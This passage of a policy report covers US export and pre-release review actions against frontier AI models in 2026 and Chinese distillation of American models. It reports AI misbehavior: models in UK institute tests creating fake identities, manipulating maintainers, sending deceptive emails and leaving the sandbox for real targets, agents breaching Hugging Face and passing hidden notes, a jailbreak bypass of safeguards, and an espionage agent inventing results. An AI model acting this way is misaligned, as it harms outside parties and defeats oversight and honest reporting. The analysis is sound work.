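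US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would fill the gap. It would define remote access as access by a foreign person, through a network connection, from outside the item's physical location. It would apply only if the Secretary of Commerce determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* page. It was still in the Senate Banking Committee that August, according to Policy Soup's page of the same name.

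Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown see the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to grant it. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an endorsement published while Fable 5 was offline, also describes remote access as a dangerous loophole in existing law. Its main example is Chinese use of advanced chips in the cloud. The bill would be easier to apply to chips, which are plainly items under export law. The government would still have to show that a hosted model is an item.

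### Kessler's testimony and Legion's lawsuit

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval.

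Asked about Jassy, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was CAISI's job. But the only public account of CAISI's opinion is Anthropic's, and it is favorable. CAISI may well have told officials something else in private.

Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company cooperate with a review process that is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed on June 2. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of giving it more money for enforcement. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the Commerce Department was making major policy through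 private letters to single companies.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order set aside. The American company, which has developers in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had a contract to use it. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion also planned to ask for an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion says the government exceeded its authority under laws including the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Legion argues that no existing classification covers access to a hosted model. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argues Anthropic acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences".

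A week later the government lifted the order, and no ruling has come to light since. Legion has its access back, so a judge might dismiss the case as moot unless Legion can show that the same thing is likely to happen again. Kessler's remark about tools would help Legion show this. Similarly, the government relaxed its encryption controls before a final decision in Bernstein's case, and the courts never settled the constitutional question. The law firm HSF Kramer concluded that businesses may get better and faster results by negotiating with regulators than by suing them.

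### Why nobody could check nationality

The order treated foreigners differently from Americans, but Anthropic could not tell which customers were which. Billing and internet addresses suggest where a customer is but don't show citizenship. The export rules count a permanent resident as American but not a visiting foreign student, and both can have the same billing and internet addresses. Many people also use Claude models through another company's product, in which case Anthropic may know only the company.

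Until June 12 Anthropic had little reason to ask customers about their citizenship. BIS had said in 2009 that cloud providers did not need to, and consumer software companies don't normally collect proof of citizenship. Even if Anthropic had been willing, it could not have collected that proof within 90 minutes from a customer base it put at hundreds of millions.

The June 26 exemption avoided the problem by approving institutions. A bank on the list could give Mythos 5 to its employees whatever their nationality, so Anthropic only had to identify the bank. This was much closer to Glasswing's original design than to a rule about foreign persons, and like Glasswing it worked because there were only about a hundred names to check.

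Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer notes. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told companies that use AI tools to consider whether they need their own controls for checking users' nationality. A second order might therefore be easier to carry out as written, with Americans keeping their access and everyone else losing it. That would disrupt the United States less, but it would also offer less protection, because the June shutdown unintentionally stopped misuse by Americans too.

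### What the order restrained

Fable 5 was available for just over three days, then offline for almost 19. Every customer lost access, though most had nothing to do with hacking. Glasswing's partners lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, a noticeable part of the head start that Anthropic had put at 6 to 12 months. The loss may have been modest, however. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which suggests that partners may have been able to go back to Mythos Preview, and it describes Mythos 5 as comparable to that model or somewhat stronger in most cases.

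The restriction also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading developers were born abroad, and conclude that the ban locked most of them out of their own models. That overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, who would not count as foreign persons. Still, the ban must have cut off some of the people who knew the safeguards best during the two weeks Anthropic spent rebuilding them.

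No public evidence shows that the order stopped an adversary. Officials have not named anyone who used Amazon's bypass to attack a system, or confirmed that a China-linked group had access. Any attacker who knew of the bypass lost the use of it, first through the shutdown and then through the new classifier, but according to Anthropic's tests, the same attacker could have got the same results from Kimi K2.7. If Chinese intelligence had a route to Mythos through a partner in South Korea, the order would have closed it, and the list of June 26 would have kept it closed. That would have been a real achievement, but the claim that the route existed depends on an anonymous report that the government has not backed up.

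Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the day after the shutdown and promoted it as one that no government could switch off.

The settlement also affected ordinary users. Anthropic admits that its new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that Opus 4.8 then answers instead. The company has not published a new rate, but the original figure of 5 percent of sessions gives some idea of the problem. If one session in 1,000 were an attempt at misuse and the classifiers caught every one, they would interrupt 49 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Because misuse is rare, almost any increase in caution mainly affects people who were doing nothing wrong. The interruptions are fairly mild, since the user still gets an answer from a capable model, but programmers had bought Fable 5 for this sort of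 work.

### The defense of the order and the security researchers' letter

The strongest argument for the order starts from Anthropic's own claims. The company had said in April that a model of this kind was too dangerous to sell, and in June it sold one, with safeguards as the only barrier. It also said that universal jailbreaks would probably be found eventually. Then a company with a large investment in Anthropic, and therefore money to lose, warned officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. Officials could not know that evening whether the flaw was minor or whether someone would soon find a way to do more with it. A hosted model can be restored in three weeks, but an attack on a power grid or a bank can do irreversible damage. According to Sacks, officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw, and it refused. They also had no better statutory tool, and Amodei had written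 only days earlier that the government should have the power to block a dangerous release.

This is a reasonable argument for pausing Fable 5 for a few days, but a less convincing one for the order Lutnick wrote. The order's terms left Americans at home free to use the bypass, and American criminals attack hospitals too. The order also covered Mythos 5, where the jailbreak was irrelevant. Amodei had asked for third-party assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions, and a confidential letter provides neither. The emergency also became harder to see once Anthropic had shown that older models could do the same things, which it was saying publicly on the first night.

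Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organized the open letter against the order. It had 42 signatures when iTnews reported on it, from people at companies such as Adobe, Nvidia and Sophos, and nearly 150 when Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories mainly argued that programmers need AI to find and fix flaws in new code, and in decades of old code, faster than adversaries can. They also wrote that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security people had joked about them on launch day. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

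Stamos was exaggerating a little, since the government let Mythos 5 return for defensive work within ten days of that remark. Still, the worry about incentives is sound. Vulnerabilities have to be found before they can be fixed, but if showing that a model can find them is enough to get it taken off the market, developers will make their public models worse at finding them. Anthropic's new classifier already does this to some extent.

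The signatories disagreed about whether AI should be regulated, but agreed that any controls should come from scientific evaluation and a democratic rule-making process. Defense One (2026) reports that they also asked for transparent enforcement with "appropriate time given to remediate". Anthropic reportedly got 90 minutes, compared with the 90 days software companies conventionally get to fix a flaw.

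## GPT-5.6 and the US system of review before release

Lutnick's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to models that people were already using. Ten days earlier, on June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a process for the government to review models like these before release. In late June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 became the first model to go through something like this process, which officials had not finished designing.

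### The terms of Executive Order 14409

Earlier plans for the order were stronger. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) relayed reports in May that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting every new model, though some officials wanted only first access, with no power to block a release. A draft asked developers for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). Trump planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The version he signed shortened the maximum access period from 90 days to 30.

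*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gives officials 60 days to build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model crosses the threshold and becomes a "covered frontier model". Because only cyber ability counts, a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

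Testing ability directly avoids the main weakness of the Diffusion framework's 10²⁶-operation threshold, which became steadily less effective as algorithms improved. But developers can't see the tests, so they have to ask whether a model is covered.

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would let a developer ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The 30 days in the order run up to the release to trusted partners, although many news reports describe them as running up to the public release. A developer that planned to give partners a model on September 1 could give it to officials on August 2. The public might not get it until October, because the order sets no limit on how long the partner stage lasts.

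The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. The clearinghouse would coordinate searches for software flaws to avoid duplicated work, confirm the flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. Patching is the right problem to address, since maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by November. But the order's section on grants directs officials to look for money for AI that detects vulnerabilities, which would add to the maintainers' backlog. The order also tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, few of which could have joined Project Glasswing, get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

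Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes the government to create a mandatory license for AI models. People often describe the clause as a ban on such licenses, but it is narrower and leaves other laws unchanged, including the export law that Lutnick used on June 12. A later clause provides that the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that thought officials had turned the framework into a license could not sue based on the order alone.

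### GPT-5.6 in preview, June 26 to July 9

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked the company to start with a small set of government-approved partners. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

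Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the limited release on June 24 and said it was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, according to The Information. Altman also spoke to Lutnick that day. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

The preview opened on June 26 with three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the participants' names with the government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that around 20 organizations took part and that OpenAI did not disclose their names or types.

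OpenAI objected to the arrangement in the same announcement, saying it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It complied with the request because it saw this as the surest route to a wide release within weeks, while officials developed a repeatable process. On social media, Altman called the limited launch "bad news".

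CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 8 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the three models to the public the next day, as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports.

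OpenAI's own tests partly support the comparison with Mythos. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested Sol on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the level of cyber ability it classes as critical.

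For its last eight days, the preview also no longer served one of its purposes, which was to keep that level of ability off the market. Fable 5, a rival model built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, had gone back on sale to anyone on July 1. Officials may still have had good reason to wait, because OpenAI's safeguards were different from Anthropic's and needed their own tests.

### Who chose the customers

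OpenAI's announcement said it had shared a list with the government, but Altman wrote in a memo to staff, quoted by The Decoder, that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". If OpenAI needs approval for each customer, it no longer makes the final choice, as it would if it only shared its list.

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating who could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's summary of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, says the government had taken over this decision through a program called Gold Eagle, and that the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary. Quartz (2026) quotes an official as saying that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest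 entirely with the companies", but describes the GPT-5.6 list as state-curated.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The executive order provides for officials to help select trusted partners, and for a few days in late June a legally binding letter determined who could use Mythos 5. After that, the government could truthfully say that it required nothing, but a developer that had just watched Anthropic lose two models for almost three weeks had good reason to treat advice as an instruction. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its own case voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Nobody has published an example of an official removing a name from OpenAI's list. Such an example would show more clearly who had the final decision.

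### The August framework

The 60 days ran out on August 1. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been ready on time, but the White House would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and others. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

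Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the August meetings, whom Axios interviewed for another *Scoop* (2026). A covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities that poses a national security risk, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release. The review lasts up to 30 days. Officials from several agencies examine the model, which stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

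Employees would also have limited access to the model during this time. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would partly cover companies' internal use of unreleased models, which rules about public release usually miss. It would also give companies a reason to keep reviews short, since their engineers would have to work without their best model.

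The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The order had mentioned only cyber ability. Under the framework, a model could cross the NSA's threshold and still escape review because its developer planned to publish the weights. Testing before release would be most valuable for open-weight models.

The best defense of excluding open models is that a voluntary American scheme could not have covered the most important ones, which are Chinese. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, said the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", and officials were considering other measures against those models. Mandatory review of American open models alone would have put them at a disadvantage, but voluntary review wouldn't burden anyone who did not want it. Nolan found that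 companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models.

### Gemini 4, GPT-6 and Fable 5.2

Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before releasing it in July, according to Forlini. It then released both of its leading Gemini 4 models in two stages. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that a small group of cybersecurity partners got Gemini 4 Argon first. Gemini 4 Carbon went first to selected defenders in Google's Fairwind program, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its general release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*.

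| Model | Limited release | Wider release | Days between | First users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | July 9 | 13 | About 20 organizations known to the government |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30 | October 13 | 13 | Google's cybersecurity partners |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 28 | November 10 | 13 | Selected defenders in Google's program |

The identical intervals might mean that two weeks has become the normal length of a preview, perhaps because officials or the companies' own testers need about that long. But three cases are too few to rule out coincidence.

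Google said it held Carbon back to gather feedback and improve the model's guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a summary of the announcement on the software directory TrustList, reports that Google also said it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing. If that summary is accurate, review may have affected the timing, but there is no sign that officials asked for the delay as they did with GPT-5.6.

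The visible restrictions on GPT-6 and Fable 5.2 are the access levels in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own programs. The companies created such levels before the framework existed and would probably have kept them without it, so the levels don't show whether officials reviewed these models or influenced their release.

### What a review can find and change in 30 days

Reviewers can measure how well a model finds flaws and writes exploits with its safeguards off by setting it tasks with known answers, which gives results within days. Measuring the safeguards is harder, because testers who fail to break them may just not have tried long enough. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A government lab could afford to run the same search in 30 days, with about 970 of those chips running nonstop, but the search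 would not end there. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it planned to keep looking for jailbreaks after release and to fix the ones people reported.

Public accounts of CAISI's work on GPT-5.6 don't include test results. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed more about a set of cybersecurity evaluations in July. According to Nolan, the institute counted 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software site GitHub, tried to manipulate maintainers and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviors, but its researchers still did not fully understand why the models had left the test environment for real targets.

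A test of exploit-writing skill alone would have missed this behavior, so the finding is a good argument for outside evaluation. But the response Nolan describes was better network controls and monitoring at the institute, which make later tests safer but don't change either model. Customers were already using Mythos 5, and Sol went on general sale the same month.

The clearest case of a developer changing a model's safeguards under government pressure is Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5. CAISI verified that it reliably blocked the technique from Amazon's report, according to Techopedia. This is decent evidence that government testers can check a repair, but it doesn't show that a review would have found the flaw, which Amazon's researchers found two days after the public launch. No change to GPT-5.6 is documented. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*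 (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had altered the models before their release, and OpenAI did not answer Nextgov's questions in time.

If reviewers discover on day 10 that a model can reliably break into a common type of hospital system, the developer probably can't remove that skill in the remaining 20 days without retraining the model and making it worse at ordinary programming. It can instead adjust the classifiers, limit who gets access or postpone the launch. Anthropic took 18 days to train a classifier against one known technique and get the controls lifted, so a month leaves time for about one such repair. The request for near-final models lets reviewers test what the public will use, but it leaves the developer less time to make changes.

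A finding can also help defenders prepare, but this too takes longer than the reviews have lasted. Each preview lasted 13 days, about a seventh of the 90 days conventionally allowed for fixing a flaw.

Some dangers arise before any review would begin. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's security researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. Anthropic confirmed three similar breaches by its models, and one of Meta's models broke into another company's systems during a safety test. A review in the last month before release comes too late to prevent such harm, but secure storage and access logs would help if developers used them from the start.

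### Secrecy, favoritism and the advantage to large firms

The government has a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government would learn which attacks American officials fear most. But the executive order classifies only the benchmark. Publishing the definition of a covered model, the criteria for trusted partners or the steps of a review would not reveal any test questions.

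Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling", and Forlini could not determine why it was made. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know its contents. Developers do publish some information about their testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has sections on independent external testing.

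Secrecy also makes it hard to answer charges of favoritism. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, imagines officials secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. He also imagines them delaying one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or demanding political changes to a model's answers as a condition of release. He gives no evidence that officials have done any of this. But the complaint isn't only partisan, since Adam Thierer of R Street, which favors free markets, also described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

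Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, denied in May that the administration was "picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). The record since then is ambiguous. Anthropic received a legal order with a threat of prosecution, while OpenAI received a request. OpenAI had not yet launched its model and had been showing it to officials for weeks, which may be enough to explain the difference, but Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon might also explain it. If the government published its criteria, outsiders could check whether officials had applied the same standard to both companies.

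Conner concedes that the government may sometimes need to act against a dangerous model and that the June action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

The effect on smaller companies is mixed. Only a handful of firms were present when officials introduced the framework, and smaller developers and open-model developers told Nolan they feared that customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. Large companies can also more easily spare experts to spend weeks in Washington. But a company whose models are behind the frontier has nothing to submit for review. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed developers than of Chinese competition, which would explain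 why it left open models alone. The largest developers therefore bear the direct burden of review, but they also gain an advantage by helping to shape the rules.

About 20 organizations got GPT-5.6 almost two weeks before their competitors, who could not find out which organizations had access or how to join them. It was also unclear in August whether any foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

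### The cost of delay

OpenAI argues that delay can be dangerous. Its system card describes GPT-5.6 as better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which gives defenders an opportunity that may shrink as models improve at attacking. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), similarly urges deploying such tools quickly and widely, along with trusted access programs and an effective process for repairs. Giving a few partners early access is compatible with this if they are the right partners and everyone else gets access soon after.

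The wait has been short so far. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a 13-day preview uses up 6 to 11 percent of that lead. That is a fairly small loss, but defenders also don't gain much from such a short preview.

Longer reviews would fit badly with the pace of releases. Google announced Carbon 28 days after Argon, so full 30-day reviews of the two would have overlapped. Under the 90-day period in the original draft, a developer releasing models at that rate would have about three under review at once. The government can run reviews in parallel only if it has enough testers. Otherwise, models would wait for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they are.

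### Approval before release in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three proposals that would give review a basis in law, but none had passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on whether a developer would need permission first.

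Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, a mandatory license that the executive order did not authorize. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would allow the government to block a model but would not set binding federal safety standards. Trahan had argued in August that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so they could see a model long before its last month of development. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

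The choice between requiring approval for a release and only allowing the government to block it matters most when the regulator is slow or uncertain. A backlog stops releases if approval is required, as it could for encryption exporters in the 1990s, but lets models through untested if the government can only block them. The limits of current tests are a reason to prefer a power to block. If David Krueger is right that tests can't show a model to be safe, a regulator could use a test result to justify a block but not an approval.

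## Copying a closed model through its outputs and through false accounts

A developer that keeps its model's weights private and vets its customers still sends those customers the model's answers. Competitors can train their own models on these answers, and people the developer refuses to serve can get answers through someone else's account. In 2026 Anthropic and the US government accused many of China's leading AI companies of doing both with American models.

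### How distillation works

Distillation trains a weaker model, called the student, on the answers of a stronger one, called the teacher. The student's developer writes a large set of questions or tasks, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. The developer discards the bad answers and trains the student on the rest, adjusting its weights until it is likely to produce the same words. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights. Answers that spell out the reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

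Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that distill a competitor's model without permission.

Developers can start copying a closed model with relatively few of its answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They could then reuse the examples without paying OpenAI again.

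A copier can target general ability or one skill, such as coding. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes copying a single skill as the more relevant threat to hosted models, because the copier can use all its queries on something valuable.

### What the student learns

In January 2025, DeepSeek measured the gain from training on a stronger model's outputs. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The resulting model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8 percent for R1. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by reinforcement learning alone, letting it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, and that model solved 47 percent.

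In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) got a different result on mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost all their comparisons. The difference may come from the teachers, since their teacher model had only 14 billion parameters, while R1 was far larger than its student.

In the same experiments, models that went through distillation and then reinforcement learning did best. Distillation let a student model solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it more likely to succeed on the first. A company that copies a rival's model therefore gets a better starting point for its own training. Javaheri and colleagues tested the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how much a frontier model would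 gain.

The student does not become a full copy of the teacher. Its developer still has to pre-train a capable model, which requires advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation could come to depend on other companies' breakthroughs.

The teacher's safeguards don't transfer to the student either, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company also says its research found that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. It doesn't quantify this effect. If the finding holds, Fable 5's filters protect less than they seem to, since a copier could avoid every question about hacking and still train a student that is better at hacking.

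### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or just under 700 per account. In September it added much larger numbers:

| Developer | February report | September report | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Software engineering, long tasks, reasoning |
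| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding and conversation |

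The September counts come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic had accused Alibaba in a June letter to senators of conducting 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. The later figure is more than five times as large, though it covers a partly different period.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A copier this quick can start learning from a model almost as soon as it is released to the public.

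Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. For example, it says data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic holds the records. But in a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named some of the same companies, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun of copying variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

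OpenAI has made similar complaints since early 2025. In a February 12, 2026 memo to the House Select Committee on the CCP, it accused DeepSeek of continuing to distill American models.

DeepSeek had disputed the earlier accusations about R1. None of the three companies in Anthropic's February report had responded publicly when TechInformed covered it. China's Ministry of Commerce answered the American agencies in September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. This description of distillation is accurate, but it does not address the fraudulent accounts.

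### How much the copying contributed

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The three agencies went further and called it the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

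The agencies' advisory gets some dates wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates to V3 and R1, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have come out too late to be copied by mid-2025.

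They also accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Johnson (2026) reports in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that a White House official had made the same accusation in July. Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days in total when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. That is long enough to collect material for the last stages of training, but Moonshot must have done most of the work on such a large model earlier. It could have used other American models for that earlier work, and Anthropic's September report mostly describes Moonshot copying Claude Opus.

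The amount of text is also small compared with a model's pre-training data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would equal about 1 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. Exchanges about coding can be much longer, and a good worked solution is far more useful for training than an average web page, so the share of text understates the benefit. But Alibaba must have got most of its training data elsewhere.

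Anthropic, which supports chip controls, has a stake in this argument. It says that people who are unaware of the copying wrongly take China's progress as evidence that the controls don't work. Chinese companies have the opposite interest, in presenting their models as their own achievement. Copying probably helped a good deal with reasoning and coding, which developers teach mainly after pre-training. Measuring how much it helped would require training the same Chinese model without the American models' answers, and no company has published such a comparison.

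### Resold access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers, often called "transfer stations", offer access anyway through accounts they control. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and Moonshot used another network of 5,380 accounts. These numbers don't show how many people use resold access, since many customers can share an account.

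Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained on transcripts it bought this way. Anthropic also believes MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Rules about who may use a model can fail even when users don't try to break them, because users may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. One of these customers, whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a single person. The requests DeepSeek forwarded included some from an IT worker handling data from a Russian defense agency.

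### The espionage campaign of 2025

A state-linked group can also misuse a hosted model without copying it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it had detected in September, named GTG-1002, and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group misrepresented the purpose of the work to Anthropic's coding agent and used it to target roughly thirty organizations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

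The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, including finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. The agent overstated or invented some results, so people had to check them. The group's other tools were mostly simple and open source.

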